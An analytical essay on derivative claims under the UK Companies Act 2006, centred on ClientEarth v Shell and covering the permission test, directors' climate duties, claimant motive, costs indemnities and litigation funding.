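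His main complaint is that judges defer too readily to boards. In *Kleanthous v Paphitis* (2011), a minority shareholder wanted to bring a claim of about £120 million against the businessman Theo Paphitis and other directors. The company asked its chief executive and finance director to consider the matter, and they decided against suing. One of them had been a director of several other companies associated with Paphitis. Mr Justice Newey nevertheless accepted that they were better placed than he was to judge the company's commercial interests. A Delaware court applying *Zapata* could have overruled them.

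Newey had other grounds for refusing permission, though. Law Gazette's *Minority shareholder* reports that he said there was no set threshold for the strength of a claim, but put this one's chances of success at significantly less than even. Gibbs and Ogbonnaya add that the defendants owned about 85% of the shares, so most of any money they paid to the company could have come back to them.

There is a reasonable case for a strict filter. Keay acknowledges that without one, a company could face so many suits that they partly paralysed its business. The Law Commission recommended a permission requirement partly because it worried about a marked increase in litigation. Judges also have a point when they say they are not trained to run companies. Keay replies that Parliament gave them the decision anyway, and that they cannot decide whether a claim is in a company's interests without second-guessing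 its directors to some extent. This seems right as a reading of the Act, but it does not address the judges' lack of business training.

He proposes that ratification should no longer stop a claim at the permission stage, as is already the case in Canada and Australia. He would also let courts accept applications from anyone with a genuine interest in the company, including employees, who often know more than shareholders about what the directors are doing. Courts could also award part of the money recovered to the shareholders, as New Zealand courts can, so that the person who takes the risk of suing has something to gain.

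Gibbs and Ogbonnaya suggest the more modest change of giving shareholders better access to information. The standard articles of association give a British shareholder no general right to inspect the company's records, yet a judge will want solid evidence of wrongdoing before the lawsuit has properly begun. In *Franbar v Patel* (2008), the directors had withheld financial information from a shareholder with 25% of the company. The judge thought they had probably done things the company could sue over, but refused permission, partly because the claims did not yet show obvious breaches of duty. Gibbs and Ogbonnaya do not expect better access to produce many bad claims, since the rest of the permission test and the risk of paying the other side's costs would still deter them.

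## ClientEarth v Shell

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, owned 27 of Shell's roughly seven billion shares when it brought a derivative claim against all eleven of the company's directors, accusing them of mismanaging the risk that climate change posed to Shell. The High Court judge, Trower, dismissed its application for permission to continue the claim without a hearing on 12 May 2023. ClientEarth asked for a hearing to reconsider the decision, and on 24 July he refused permission again because he did not think it had shown a prima facie case (Trower, 2023, *ClientEarth-v-Shell Plc*). All 21 claims in Gibbs and Ogbonnaya's study had passed the stage at which this case ended.

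Carnwath (2024) found Trower's reasons in *ClientEarth v Shell* unpersuasive on almost every point. Carnwath, a former Supreme Court justice, chaired the Law Commission when it completed its work on the reforms that led to the 2006 Act.

### The complaint against the board

Shell's directors owe their duties to Shell, so ClientEarth had to argue that climate change could harm the company. ClientEarth said that demand for oil and gas could fall and that governments could restrict drilling. Shell might then have stranded assets, such as oil fields that it had paid for but could no longer run at a profit. Shell broadly agreed that climate change exposed it to serious risks, so the dispute was about whether the directors were responding reasonably.

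In April 2021 the board published a strategy for making Shell a net zero business by 2050. ClientEarth accepted that target but said the directors had no realistic plan for meeting it.

ClientEarth complained partly about which emissions Shell had promised to cut. Scope 1 emissions come directly from a company's own operations, and Scope 2 emissions come from generating the energy it uses. Scope 3 includes what customers emit when they burn its products, and ClientEarth's *Claimant’s Skeleton Argument for Oral Hearing on 12.07.2023* (2023) put this at over 90% of Shell's total. Shell planned to halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030, but it had no target for total Scope 3 emissions before 2050. It aimed to cut the carbon intensity of the products it sold (the emissions per unit of energy) by 20% by 2030. ClientEarth objected that this need not reduce total emissions. If a company cuts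 its carbon intensity by 20% but sells 25% more energy, it emits as much as before.

ClientEarth also said that Shell's investments did not fit its target. Shell had 27 significant oil and gas projects under construction, holding about 2.5 billion barrels of oil. Only 12% to 14% of its capital spending went to its renewables and energy solutions business. Shell was also relying on carbon capture and carbon credits, which ClientEarth thought would not reduce the main financial risk, a collapse in the value of the fossil fuel business.

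Finally, ClientEarth accused the directors of having no plan to comply with a Dutch court order. In May 2021 the Hague District Court had ordered Shell to cut its emissions by a net 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019.

The legal basis for all this was section 172 (the duty to promote the company's success) and section 174 (the duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence). ClientEarth said that, for a company such as Shell, these sections gave rise to six "incidental" duties:

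- to base judgments about climate risk on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion;
- to give climate risk appropriate weight;
- to take reasonable measures to protect Shell's long-term profitability and resilience as the world moves towards limiting warming to 1.5°C;
- to adopt strategies that are reasonably likely to meet Shell's own climate targets;
- to keep those strategies reasonably within the control of present and future directors;
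- to make sure that Shell takes reasonable steps to meet its legal obligations.

ClientEarth asked for a declaration that the directors had breached their duties, and an injunction requiring them to adopt a lawful strategy for managing climate risk and to comply with the Dutch order immediately. It did not ask for damages.

### How the judge read the first stage of the test

Shell did not have to respond at this stage, but it filed a long written submission and had four barristers at the hearing. ClientEarth wanted Trower to take its evidence at its highest and leave any dispute about it for later. Trower instead took the evidence at its "reasonable highest", which he thought let him examine it critically without having to assume that every alleged fact was true.

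Trower also held that courts should consider the discretionary factors in section 263, such as the claimant's good faith and the views of other shareholders, from the start. ClientEarth had argued that these should wait until the full permission hearing. Under Trower's approach, a claimant must prepare for most of the permission test before the company has filed any evidence.

### What the directors' duties required

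Trower rejected the six incidental duties because imposing them would have meant telling the directors how to run Shell's business, including how much weight to give climate risk, and section 172 leaves those decisions to the directors. He quoted Lord Wilberforce's remark in an earlier case that courts will not act as "a kind of supervisory board" over honest management decisions. ClientEarth replied that the six duties were only what the statute meant in Shell's situation, and that its claim could succeed without them.

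ClientEarth then argued that proving the directors' decisions irrational would prove a breach of section 172. Trower disagreed, because section 172 concerns what the director actually believed. A director who honestly holds a mistaken and unreasonable view of the company's interests does not breach it. If a decision is irrational enough, a judge may infer that the director did not honestly believe in it, but the irrationality is only evidence of bad faith. Trower saw no evidence of bad faith here. ClientEarth's own case was that the directors had policies for reaching net zero, which suggested that they had considered what was in Shell's interests.

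Carnwath thinks this discussion was a distraction, because nobody disputed that the directors had chosen their strategy in good faith. There are also exceptions to the focus on belief. The Supreme Court justice Sales (2025), in *Directors’ duties and climate change*, explained that the test becomes objective if a director never considered the company's interests at all, or unreasonably overlooked a very important one. Neither exception was much use against a board that had published a strategy on the very subject. (The courts have since returned to what directors' good faith means, in the 2026 ruling in *Saxon Woods v Costa*.)

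Section 174 was more promising for ClientEarth because it sets an objective standard of care. Both sides accepted that the question was whether the directors' decisions fell outside the range reasonably open to them at the time. Trower called this test demanding. ClientEarth had to show a prima facie case that the directors had no reasonable basis for concluding that they were acting in Shell's interests. Sales compares section 174 with the *Wednesbury* test in public law, under which a court can overturn a public body's decision if no reasonable body could have made it. Claimants occasionally meet that standard.

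### Whether the board had already struck the balance

At the hearing ClientEarth put more emphasis on the board's own target. The directors had decided that reaching net zero by 2050 was in Shell's interests, and ClientEarth asked Trower to review only whether the measures they had chosen could achieve it. Trower accepted Shell's argument that this was illogical, because if judges should leave the choice of strategy to the board, they should leave the choice of means to the board too.

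He also thought the claim had a "fundamental defect". Directors of a business as large as Shell have to balance climate risk against many other commercial considerations. ClientEarth had looked at only one part of their decision, and had not explained how they had got the balance so wrong that no reasonable director could have agreed with them. ClientEarth answered that only the directors knew how they had reached their conclusions, and that it could not be expected to analyse their reasoning before seeing Shell's internal documents.

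In Carnwath's view, the directors had already weighed climate change against other considerations when they adopted the strategy, and had settled on net zero by 2050. He says the remaining question was whether they had any credible policies for reaching that target, and that Trower failed entirely to address it. He adds that the judgment does not make clear which policies, if any, Shell relied on.

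Trower listed Shell's main measures, including selling more gas relative to oil, selling more electricity and low-carbon fuel, carbon capture, and offsetting. But he did not examine whether together they could bring Shell's emissions to net zero, which was what ClientEarth wanted to know.

The disagreement is about what a board commits itself to when it adopts a target. If the directors have concluded that Shell must reach net zero by 2050 to prosper, a plan that cannot get it there fails by their own standard. A judge could rule on that without taking a view on the future of oil. Carnwath is right that this is a narrower question than whether Shell should be in the oil business.

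However, a board can adopt a long-term target without deciding how quickly to pursue it. Trower stressed that directors must keep an open mind and that their duty to weigh competing considerations continues for as long as they hold office. If demand for oil stays high for longer than expected, they may reasonably decide to move slowly towards the target at first. The target was 27 years away when he gave judgment, so the lack of an interim Scope 3 target did not in itself prove that Shell would miss it. ClientEarth needed to show that the delay made the target practically unreachable, and that no reasonable director could think otherwise.

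A practical argument also supports Trower's caution. If shareholders could use a company's voluntary targets to sue its directors, boards might set vaguer targets or none. The worry about his approach is that a board can announce an ambitious target, do little to meet it, and face no consequences under these duties as long as it has some policies and has thought about the matter.

### Expert evidence and method

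Most of ClientEarth's evidence came from Paul Benson, one of its senior lawyers, who summarised research by other organisations and set out the charity's criticisms of the board. One of those organisations had estimated that Shell's emissions would have to fall by 36% between 2019 and 2030 to be consistent with reaching global net zero in 2050, but were on course to rise by 3%.

Trower gave Benson's opinions very little weight. Benson had said he had no expertise in climate science, macroeconomics, oil and gas prices or accounting. The opinions he had collected from other people were not facts, even if governments and financial markets widely accepted them. ClientEarth was accusing eleven people of making decisions that no reasonable director could make, and Trower thought such a serious accusation needed proper expert evidence from the start. He compared the claim with a negligence claim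 against a professional, which a court will sometimes strike out if no expert supports it.

ClientEarth had planned to bring experts later. Under the court rules it needed permission to rely on their evidence, and it did not want to pay for detailed reports that the judge might not admit. Carnwath was also surprised by this part of the ruling. He points out that when someone challenges a local authority's decision in court, the claimant's lawyer commonly compiles the relevant documents in a witness statement, and nobody says that an expert should have done it. He thought the main issues concerned how the directors made decisions, not technical matters, and he saw no sign that Shell disputed Benson's factual account.

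Whether an expert was necessary seems to depend on the allegation. A judge could see without one that Shell had no Scope 3 target before 2050, and that a public disclosure cited by ClientEarth anticipated a change of "0" in Shell's total Scope 3 emissions for 2030 and 2035. Trower did not mention this disclosure in either judgment. But whether a new gas field will lose money depends on forecasts of demand and prices, which a judge would struggle to assess without help. Some of the evidence on this also favoured Shell, because Benson accepted that Shell's auditors rated the risk of stranded reserves as low.

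Sales also found the lack of expert evidence somewhat surprising, since there seem to be plenty of people who could have given it. He wondered whether it had been too expensive. He thinks a claimant with better evidence might get past the permission stage, but he expects the company would then call its own experts, and that a court might struggle to choose between them.

Trower's next reason was that no method of achieving Shell's reductions was universally accepted. ClientEarth replied that there could be several reasonable ways to reach a goal and Shell's approach could still be none of them. Carnwath similarly says that the lack of an agreed method does not answer the charge that Shell had no credible method at all. Their logic is sound, since doctors may disagree about the best treatment for an infection but still agree that some treatments are useless.

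Trower's July judgment is easier to defend on this point than his May judgment. In May he treated the lack of an agreed method as sufficient reason to doubt the claim, whereas in July he tied it to the lack of expert evidence. Without an expert to say which approaches were reasonable, he had little basis for concluding that Shell's was unreasonable.

### What a court could order

Trower thought a judge would be very unlikely to grant the injunction. English courts will not order someone to run a business in a particular way if that would require constant supervision, and an order to adopt a strategy "in compliance with" the directors' duties would not have specified what they had to do. The parties would have kept returning to court to argue over whether Shell was complying, and Trower thought the disruption could seriously damage the company.

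ClientEarth said that the judge could write a precise order after a trial, when he knew which breaches it had proved. If the fault was the lack of absolute emissions targets, for example, he could order Shell to set some. Trower rejected this, holding that a claimant who wants to make a company act against its directors' wishes must describe the order precisely from the start.

He also saw no legitimate purpose in a declaration. He said that courts do not express views about directors' conduct when those views would have no practical effect, and that shareholders can express such views by voting at a general meeting. ClientEarth argued it was unimaginable that the board would carry on unchanged after a judge had declared its strategy a breach of duty.

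Carnwath agrees with Trower about the injunction but not about the declaration. A public authority is expected to comply when a court declares that it has acted unlawfully, even though the declaration does not force it to, and he thinks Shell's board would have felt bound to respond in the same way. Trower's objection to the declaration seems the weakest of his reasons, because a shareholder vote showing that investors like a strategy does not settle whether the directors took reasonable care in making it.

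Shell suggested that the court could also ask whether an independent director, acting to promote Shell's success, would start this kind of lawsuit against the entire board. Trower found the question useful and thought the only possible answer was no. Under the section 172 bar on permission, that answer was enough to end the case.

### The claimant's motive

Trower then considered the claimant's good faith, which is separate from the good faith of the directors. Shell said ClientEarth was using the lawsuit to publicise and advance its own policy agenda. Benson said ClientEarth genuinely believed the claim was in the long-term interests of Shell, its shareholders and its employees. Trower had no reason to doubt him, but someone can sincerely believe a claim will help the company and still bring it for another reason.

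Trower therefore applied a "but for" test. A claimant is not acting in good faith if the claim's primary purpose is something other than the company's benefit and the claimant would not have sued without that purpose. He took the test from *Iesini*, where Lewison had reached the opposite result. Lewison found that the dominant purpose of that claim was to benefit Westrip, the company concerned. He concluded that nobody could say the claimants would not have sued without their collateral purpose, and so they were acting in good faith.

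Trower drew a "very clear inference" from ClientEarth's 27 shares. The claim was large and complex and would be exceptionally expensive, so he reasoned that someone with such a small stake was probably not pursuing it for Shell's members as a whole. He also thought ClientEarth was single-mindedly focused on imposing its own views about climate strategy. It had not produced enough evidence to persuade him otherwise.

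The size of ClientEarth's holding supports part of this inference. If the lawsuit had made Shell £1 billion more valuable, ClientEarth's shares would have gained less than £4, so it was obviously not suing for the money. But claimants in derivative claims are not supposed to sue for personal gain. The Act sets no minimum shareholding, so treating a tiny one as evidence of bad faith gives small shareholders an obstacle that Parliament did not create. ClientEarth argued that neither a small holding nor a policy agenda could justify an inference of bad faith.

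ClientEarth also objected to the test because the words "but for" do not appear in the Act, and Lewison had borrowed them from a case about abuse of the court process. It said the judges in that case had allowed a claimant to pursue a side benefit if it was reasonably related to the remedy sought, and that its own wish for lower emissions was closely related to the orders it wanted against Shell. It also argued that a judge should not finally decide someone's motives without hearing witnesses under cross-examination. Trower thought the test was right in principle, and that a serious unanswered question about motive already counted strongly against a claimant at the first stage.

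Carnwath accepts that ClientEarth probably would not have sued without its policy agenda, which he notes was also UK government policy. He does not think this shows a lack of good faith, because every shareholder who sues has some purpose of her own, even if only to protect the value of her shares. In his view, the direct purpose of the claim was to benefit Shell by carrying out a strategy its directors had already judged to be in its long-term interests, so the dominant purpose was proper, as in *Iesini*.

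The dominant purpose test can give a different answer from the "but for" test alone. Suppose a pension fund sues mainly because it thinks a reckless board will destroy the value of its investment, but would not have paid for the claim if it had not also cared about the harm to the public. On Trower's wording this fund should pass, because he also asked whether the ulterior purpose was the primary one, and here the concern for the public is secondary. The fund would fail if a later judge applied only the "but for" part.

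### How the other shareholders had voted

Trower also considered the views of Shell's other shareholders, as section 263(4) requires. Shell's strategy had received 88.4% of the votes cast at its annual meeting in May 2021. A progress report on the strategy received 80% in May 2022, and Trower heard that support was similar in 2023.

Holders of 12.2 million shares, about 0.17% of the company, supported ClientEarth's claim. Holders of another 12.5 million said their position was in line with its arguments. With one exception, the letters backing the lawsuit came from members of Climate Action 100+, an initiative through which investors press high-emitting companies to cut their emissions. Most of these letters appeared to follow a common template. ClientEarth pointed out that its supporters managed £450 billion between them, but that figure covers all their investments, not just their shares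 in Shell.

The activist shareholder group Follow This had won far more support for its own climate resolutions, with 30.47% of the vote in 2021 and 20.29% in 2022. Trower took these votes to show that a substantial minority wanted more information about the strategy, but did not think they showed any support for suing the directors.

He said that the level of support for the board would count strongly against permission. But the 2021 vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because ClientEarth also supported the 2050 target, and a shareholder who voted for the strategy may have wanted the directors to do more to carry it out. The percentages for the board's strategy and the Follow This resolution that year add up to almost 119%, so if about the same number of shares voted on each, at least 18% were voted for both.

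The 2022 vote is harder to discount, because by then shareholders could see what Shell was doing. Whatever the votes show, there was very little evidence of support for the lawsuit itself. Shell did not claim that any of these votes amounted to ratification, and Carnwath does not discuss them.

### After the ruling

ClientEarth applied for permission to appeal against this decision and against a separate order to pay Shell's costs. A single Court of Appeal judge refused permission without a hearing on 14 November 2023, which ended the case. Carnwath thought the lack of a hearing was unfortunate, and called the case "a missed opportunity" to examine how the Act applies to a company so exposed to climate change.

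Sales argued in 2019 that climate change might affect some companies so much that their directors would have a duty to reduce emissions. He discussed the ruling in a lecture at Durham University in February 2025. He reserved his opinion on Carnwath's criticisms, but said that it may become harder to separate financial interests from policy questions as more investors and customers care about the environment as well as returns.

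He also thought it perhaps surprising that Trower had not referred to enlightened shareholder value or to the duty to have regard to the environment. The government's notes on section 172 warn directors against merely paying lip service to the listed factors, and he thought ClientEarth was essentially accusing Shell of doing that. Trower had mentioned the environmental factor, but only as one of the things the directors had to weigh.

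Sales expects future claimants to do better by attacking how directors reached a decision than by attacking the decision itself. People disagree widely about how companies should respond to climate change, which broadens the range of choices a court will accept as reasonable. But a judge can insist that directors consider a matter properly without making the business decision for them. A board as large as Shell's is unlikely to have ignored climate change altogether, but it might have overlooked a specific danger, such as the threat of extreme weather to a particular plant.

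Sales gave two examples from 2024 of courts finding fault with governments' climate plans. The High Court held that a minister had acted irrationally over the UK's carbon budget because the evidence for his conclusion had an unexplained gap. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, which had adopted the Paris Agreement's target without a credible strategy for meeting it. Sales suggested that similar reasoning might work in company law.

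The Swiss case closely resembles ClientEarth's complaint, and it supports Carnwath's argument that a court can assess whether a plan is credible without choosing the plan. But both governments had legal obligations to the public, whereas Shell's board had set its own target and could change it. A shareholder without access to the board's papers may also struggle to find a gap in the board's reasoning.

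### The Dutch emissions order

The Dutch order had come from a lawsuit in which Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell itself over the harm its emissions did to others. Unlike ClientEarth, Milieudefensie did not have to show that Shell's directors had failed the company.

ClientEarth relied on the order in its claim against the directors, arguing that a director who knows about a court order must take reasonable steps to ensure the company obeys it. Trower held that directors owe the company no such separate duty under English law. The only question was whether the directors' response to the order had breached their ordinary duties under the Companies Act.

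On that question ClientEarth relied on a letter from a Dutch law professor, Antonius van Mierlo, who said Shell had to begin taking measures immediately. Trower read the Dutch judgment and found a passage, which van Mierlo had not mentioned, giving Shell "total freedom" to decide how to comply. ClientEarth also cited a statement by Shell's former chief executive that the company had no plans to change its strategy because of the order. Trower thought this fell far short of showing that the directors did not genuinely intend to comply. Carnwath left this part of the case aside because it raised different issues.

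The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024. If ClientEarth had won its injunction, Shell's directors would have been required to comply immediately with an order that no longer existed.

Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) explains that the Dutch appeal judges held that companies must do their part to limit global warming, under an unwritten standard of care in the Dutch Civil Code. But they would not say how much Shell had to cut. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, they considered global average targets too general to apply to a single company. Shell had already promised a bigger cut in its Scope 1 and 2 emissions than Milieudefensie wanted, and the law firm Freshfields reports that it had reduced them by 31% by 2023. Like Trower, the Dutch judges were unwilling to choose a climate strategy for Shell, although they recognised a duty to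 society that Trower did not have to consider.

Milieudefensie appealed because it thought a duty without a numerical target was not binding enough. The Dutch Supreme Court will check whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately (Insurance Journal, 2026). It heard the case in May 2026 and was still considering it in mid-October, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026). The claimants expect a ruling in the first half of 2027, though it could come as late as the third quarter (Chambers, *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, 2026).

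The appeal judges also remarked that new investments in oil and gas might conflict with Shell's duty of care, but they did not have to decide the point. Milieudefensie has since raised it in a second case. The group reports in *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) that it began the case in April 2026, asking the Dutch courts to stop Shell from drilling new oil and gas fields and to make it cut its emissions in steps between 2030 and 2050.

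## What it costs to sue

On 31 August 2023 Trower ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's legal costs as well as its own. English courts generally make the loser pay the winner's costs, which are mainly lawyers' fees, although a judge can order otherwise. If the sides cannot agree on the amount, the court assesses the bill and usually allows only what was reasonable and proportionate, so the loser pays most of the winner's costs but seldom all of them.

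In October 2026, car manufacturers that had largely defeated a set of diesel emissions claims asked the High Court for more than £120 million in interim costs. Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win* reports that the claimants warned their insurance might not cover it. These were not derivative claims, but derivative claims follow the same general rule on costs.

*Preliminary Procedures in Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Gelter, 2022) found some form of the loser-pays rule in seven of the nine countries it studied, including France and Germany. The United States is the main exception. In several of the countries with the rule, the winner can recover lawyers' fees only at an official rate, so losing costs less.

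The loser-pays rule has a good justification in ordinary lawsuits. It discourages weak claims and makes strong ones more attractive, because a claimant who wins recovers most of her costs. A derivative claimant has less to gain. She risks paying the whole bill, but if she wins, the money goes to the company and she benefits only through her shares.

Costs seem to affect how many people sue. Japanese courts used to charge a percentage of the claim as the filing fee for a derivative suit. A court decision replaced this with a modest flat fee, and Gelter thinks the change probably contributed to a considerable rise in suits in 1993. He notes that other researchers disagree and point to motives other than money.

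### The costs indemnity

A costs indemnity is a court order that the company pay the costs of a shareholder who sues on its behalf. It comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Wallersteiner v Moir* (1975). Moir had a few shares in a public company, Hartley Baird, and discovered that Dr Wallersteiner had committed grave misconduct in managing its affairs. Moir repeatedly asked the Department of Trade to appoint an inspector, and the department suggested he go to court. The Ombudsman could do nothing, and Moir was abruptly cut off when he raised the matter at shareholders' meetings.

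Moir then fought Wallersteiner in court for over ten years and won a judgment for more than £250,000. By then he had spent all his own money, as well as contributions from other shareholders. None of the £250,000 would go to him, and it might be hard to collect because Wallersteiner was in Germany. Parts of the case were unfinished, and Moir feared he would have to pay Wallersteiner's costs if he lost them.

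The judges considered three ways to help Moir: an indemnity from the company, legal aid, and a contingency fee, under which his lawyers would take a share of any winnings. They chose the indemnity. Because Moir was suing for the company's benefit, they compared him to an agent who spends his own money on his employer's authorised business and is entitled to be repaid. For the same reason, the company should normally pay even if the claim fails.

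When a court orders the company to indemnify a claimant, the other shareholders end up paying for a lawsuit they may not want. Mr Justice Walton worried about this in *Smith v Croft* (1986). A more junior judge had ordered an indemnity after hearing only the claimants, and Walton cancelled it because he saw so little substance in their claim. The judge in *Jaybird Group Ltd v Greenwood*, from the same year, was more generous, holding that a claimant need not be poor to get an indemnity and that the court should normally order one once it has decided that the claim ought to proceed for the company's benefit.

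The current court rule, 19.19 in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 19*, allows a judge to order the company to indemnify the claimant for the costs of the permission application, the claim itself, or both, but does not specify when the judge should do so. Lewison suggested in *Iesini* that a claimant who gets permission should generally get an indemnity too, but he was refusing permission in that case, so his remark does not bind other judges.

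Judges have been cautious about granting indemnities. Gelter reports Keay's finding that only two of the first eight successful applicants under the 2006 Act got one, and both were limited. Quinn Emanuel describes a more recent practice of granting indemnities in stages, as in *Re Milestar* (2023). The company pays up to a certain point in the case, and the judge then reviews the claim. This is a reasonable way to protect the company while the evidence is thin, but the claimant cannot be sure the funding will continue until trial.

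In *Leslie v Ball* (2023) the judge refused a costs indemnity even though nobody opposed permission. The claimant was also bringing an unfair prejudice petition over much the same facts and wanted to leave the association concerned. Making the association pay for one side of that dispute would have produced a "manifest inequality of arms". A claimant who seeks no personal benefit would have a better chance of getting an indemnity.

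An indemnity is also only useful if the company can pay it. In *Hughes v Burley* (2021) the company was insolvent, and the judge refused permission because the claimant had no credible plan for funding the case.

### Why ClientEarth had to pay

The indemnity does little for a claimant at the first stage, when the judge decides whether there is a prima facie case. A rule in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 19A* is supposed to limit her risk at this stage by providing that a company that takes part without an invitation will "not normally" recover the cost of doing so.

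The court had not invited Shell to take part. Shell's solicitors told the court that they would file submissions as soon as ClientEarth started the claim, and Shell later chose to attend the hearing. ClientEarth therefore argued that it should not have to pay for the submissions or the attendance. Shell sought all its costs, arguing that it had no real choice but to respond because the allegations were very serious and certain to attract publicity. It also relied on the weakness of the claim and on Trower's finding about ClientEarth's motives.

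ClientEarth replied that most derivative claims make serious allegations, and that the same rule should apply to small companies and famous ones. It said the weakness of the claim could not justify an exception, because the rule only matters when a claimant has failed to show a prima facie case. ClientEarth also thought it illogical for Shell to say that the claim was hopeless but that the judge needed four barristers' help to see this. It warned that the order Shell wanted was unprecedented and would discourage people from suing the boards of large, wealthy companies.

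Trower agreed that the weakness of the claim was of limited relevance, but he thought the rule exists to protect companies from having to deal with bad claims at all, rather than to make derivative claims less risky for claimants. A judge should consider how to limit a claimant's costs mainly after the claimant has shown a prima facie case, when she can ask for an indemnity.

He then explained why the case was far from normal:

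- ClientEarth knew the claim would get a lot of publicity, and even a finding that there was a prima facie case could have done Shell unusual harm.
- It accused every director without distinction, and it attacked Shell's future strategy instead of seeking damages for particular wrongs.
- It owned very few shares, and although other investors supported its aims, there was "little if any support" for suing.
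- A full permission hearing would have been unusually expensive, so it was proportionate for Shell to try to prevent one.

Trower added that he would probably have invited Shell to take part anyway, because its submissions had helped him and without them he might have ordered the full hearing. ClientEarth also complained that if the court had invited Shell, ClientEarth would have known to seek a costs capping order, which limits in advance what one side can recover from the other. Trower rejected this because ClientEarth could have asked for an order at any time, and he thought it would have been prudent to do so.

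Carnwath calls the decision "an unfortunate precedent", if only because future claimants cannot tell what they are risking. He accepts that the importance and complexity of the case were good reasons to let Shell take part, but does not see why they should also justify making ClientEarth pay afterwards. Shell could have applied to become a party to the application, and the judge could then have dealt with costs at the start, when ClientEarth could still seek protection. Carnwath thinks the Court of Appeal should at least have considered the question.

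Carnwath seems right about the timing. A claimant needs to know what she might have to pay before she decides whether to go on, and ClientEarth found out only after losing. Trower's reasons would also apply to almost any claim that a large listed company's board has mishandled a strategic risk, because such claims usually attract publicity, concern the whole board, and come from someone with a small stake. These claimants should probably now assume that they will pay the company's costs if they fail at the first stage, unless they have obtained a costs cap.

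### An illustrative claim

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company worth £10 billion has a £200 million claim against its directors, with a 30% chance of success. The losing side pays everyone's fees, which come to £3 million if the company loses. On average, suing would bring the company £60 million and cost it £2.1 million (70% of £3 million), so an honest board would probably sue.

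Suppose the board refuses to sue, and a shareholder with 0.01% of the company, worth £1 million, considers a derivative claim. Her share of the £60 million would be £6,000, but she would bear the whole £2.1 million. To break even, she would need 3.5% of the company, because 3.5% of £60 million is £2.1 million. That stake would cost £350 million.

In theory, a full indemnity removes the problem. If the claim fails, the company pays the £3 million, and the shareholder's part of that loss is £300. Her average cost falls to £210, which leaves her £5,790 ahead, but that is still a poor reward for a case that could take years.

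If the indemnity starts only once she has permission, the company pays for any later defeat, but she pays if the judge refuses permission. If there is a 40% chance of refusal, and it would leave her with a bill of £500,000, her average cost is £200,000. To break even, she would need about 0.34% of the company, or £34 million of shares. This is much less than 3.5%, but it still rules out nearly all individuals.

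An American lawyer working for a 25% contingency fee would earn £50 million if she won the same claim, so on average it is worth £15 million to her. If her own work costs £1.5 million and she never has to pay the other side's costs, she can expect a profit of £13.5 million. She needs a client with standing to sue, but it hardly matters how many shares the client owns.

She would also break even on a claim with only a 3% chance of success. This helps explain why Americans complain of too many shareholder suits while British writers complain of too few. Real American cases are less simple, because most settle and a judge decides the fee. Still, in one Delaware case that Gelter cites, the lawyers received more than $300 million, or 15% of a judgment of about $2 billion.

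### Why large investors rarely sue

Some institutions own enough shares to pass the break-even point. A fund with 5% of the company in the example could expect to gain £3 million at an average cost of £2.1 million. But the other shareholders would get the remaining £57 million without paying anything, which economists call free-riding. Each shareholder would prefer someone else to sue, so there may be no lawsuit even if all of them want one.

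The cost of suing is a particular problem for fund managers because the other shareholders include their competitors. If the fund wins, its rivals' shares go up by the same percentage, and the rivals have no legal bill. The manager also keeps little of the gain, which belongs to the fund's investors. A win would add £10 million to the value of the 5% holding, and a manager who charges 0.5% a year would earn an extra £50,000 a year. If the management firm has to pay for the lawsuit itself, suing makes no financial sense. It can sell the shares, vote against the directors or talk to them privately at much lower cost.

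The insurer Prudential is the best-known British exception. In 1975 the directors of Newman Industries wanted it to buy another company's assets. Prudential and other institutions wanted a merchant bank to report on the deal first, but the shareholders approved it before the report was ready, according to *Prudential Assurance* (1982). Prudential sued, claiming that the directors had misled the shareholders. *Prudential Assurance Co. Ltd. v. Newman Industries Ltd* (1980), ICLR's law report, lists 71 days in court between June 1979 and February 1980. The case then went to the Court of Appeal, where the judges criticised the way it had been run, so other institutions had little reason to bring similar claims.

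The investors who wrote letters supporting ClientEarth also risked very little, because ClientEarth was the only claimant and the only party Trower ordered to pay costs.

Free-riding also makes the good faith test harder for claimants to pass. If small shareholders have no financial reason to sue, those who do sue usually have another motive, and Trower counted that against ClientEarth. A larger shareholder would be less vulnerable to this objection, but has more to lose by upsetting the company and can more easily get the board's attention without suing.

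### Paying with someone else's money

A small shareholder might look for someone else to take the financial risk. British lawyers can work for a conditional fee, which the client pays only if she wins, but she may still have to pay the other side's costs if she loses. Since 2013 lawyers have also been able to take a share of the damages under a damages-based agreement, but Gelter reports that nobody seems to have used one in a derivative claim.

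A claimant could also use a litigation funder, a business that pays for a lawsuit in return for part of the proceeds. The Supreme Court made this harder in July 2023 in a case involving the truck maker PACCAR. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the court treated agreements that give the funder a percentage of the damages as damages-based agreements. These have to meet strict conditions, and many existing funding agreements did not, so funders could not enforce them. Funders can still charge a multiple of the money they put in, which the Court of Appeal accepted in 2025.

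The government promised in December 2025 to reverse the PACCAR ruling, but the legislative programme announced in May 2026 included no bill to do so (Akin, *UK Government Omits PACCAR Fix From 2026 King’s Speech*, 2026). On 3 September the justice minister Lord Lemos told the House of Lords that the government still intended to legislate and to introduce light-touch regulation of funders, but he gave no date (Rose, *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits*, 2026).

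Reversing PACCAR would probably not lead to many derivative claims. In an ordinary case the claimant can promise the funder part of her damages, but in a derivative claim the damages belong to the company, so the company or the court would have to agree to any payment out of them. A claim like ClientEarth's is even less attractive to a funder, because it asks for an injunction and a declaration, which produce no money.

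The remaining potential funders are those who want the lawsuit to succeed for their own reasons, such as a philanthropist or another business. In *Iesini v Westrip Holdings Ltd* (2009), a joint venture company had agreed to cover the claimants' costs, and Westrip argued that they were really suing for that company's benefit. The judge, Lewison J, did not accept this, but a claimant with a wealthy backer is likely to face the same argument.

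### Getting the evidence

A derivative claimant has to file her written evidence when she starts the claim. Each side must disclose its relevant documents later, if the claim gets that far. At the permission hearing, the judge decides on written evidence, and nobody cross-examines the directors.

Before then she has to rely mostly on public information. Shareholders in a British company can see its annual accounts and the minutes of shareholder meetings, but usually not the board papers that a Delaware stockholder can inspect. An English court can order a company to disclose documents before a case begins, but the applicant has to show which documents she needs and why, which is difficult if she does not know what exists.

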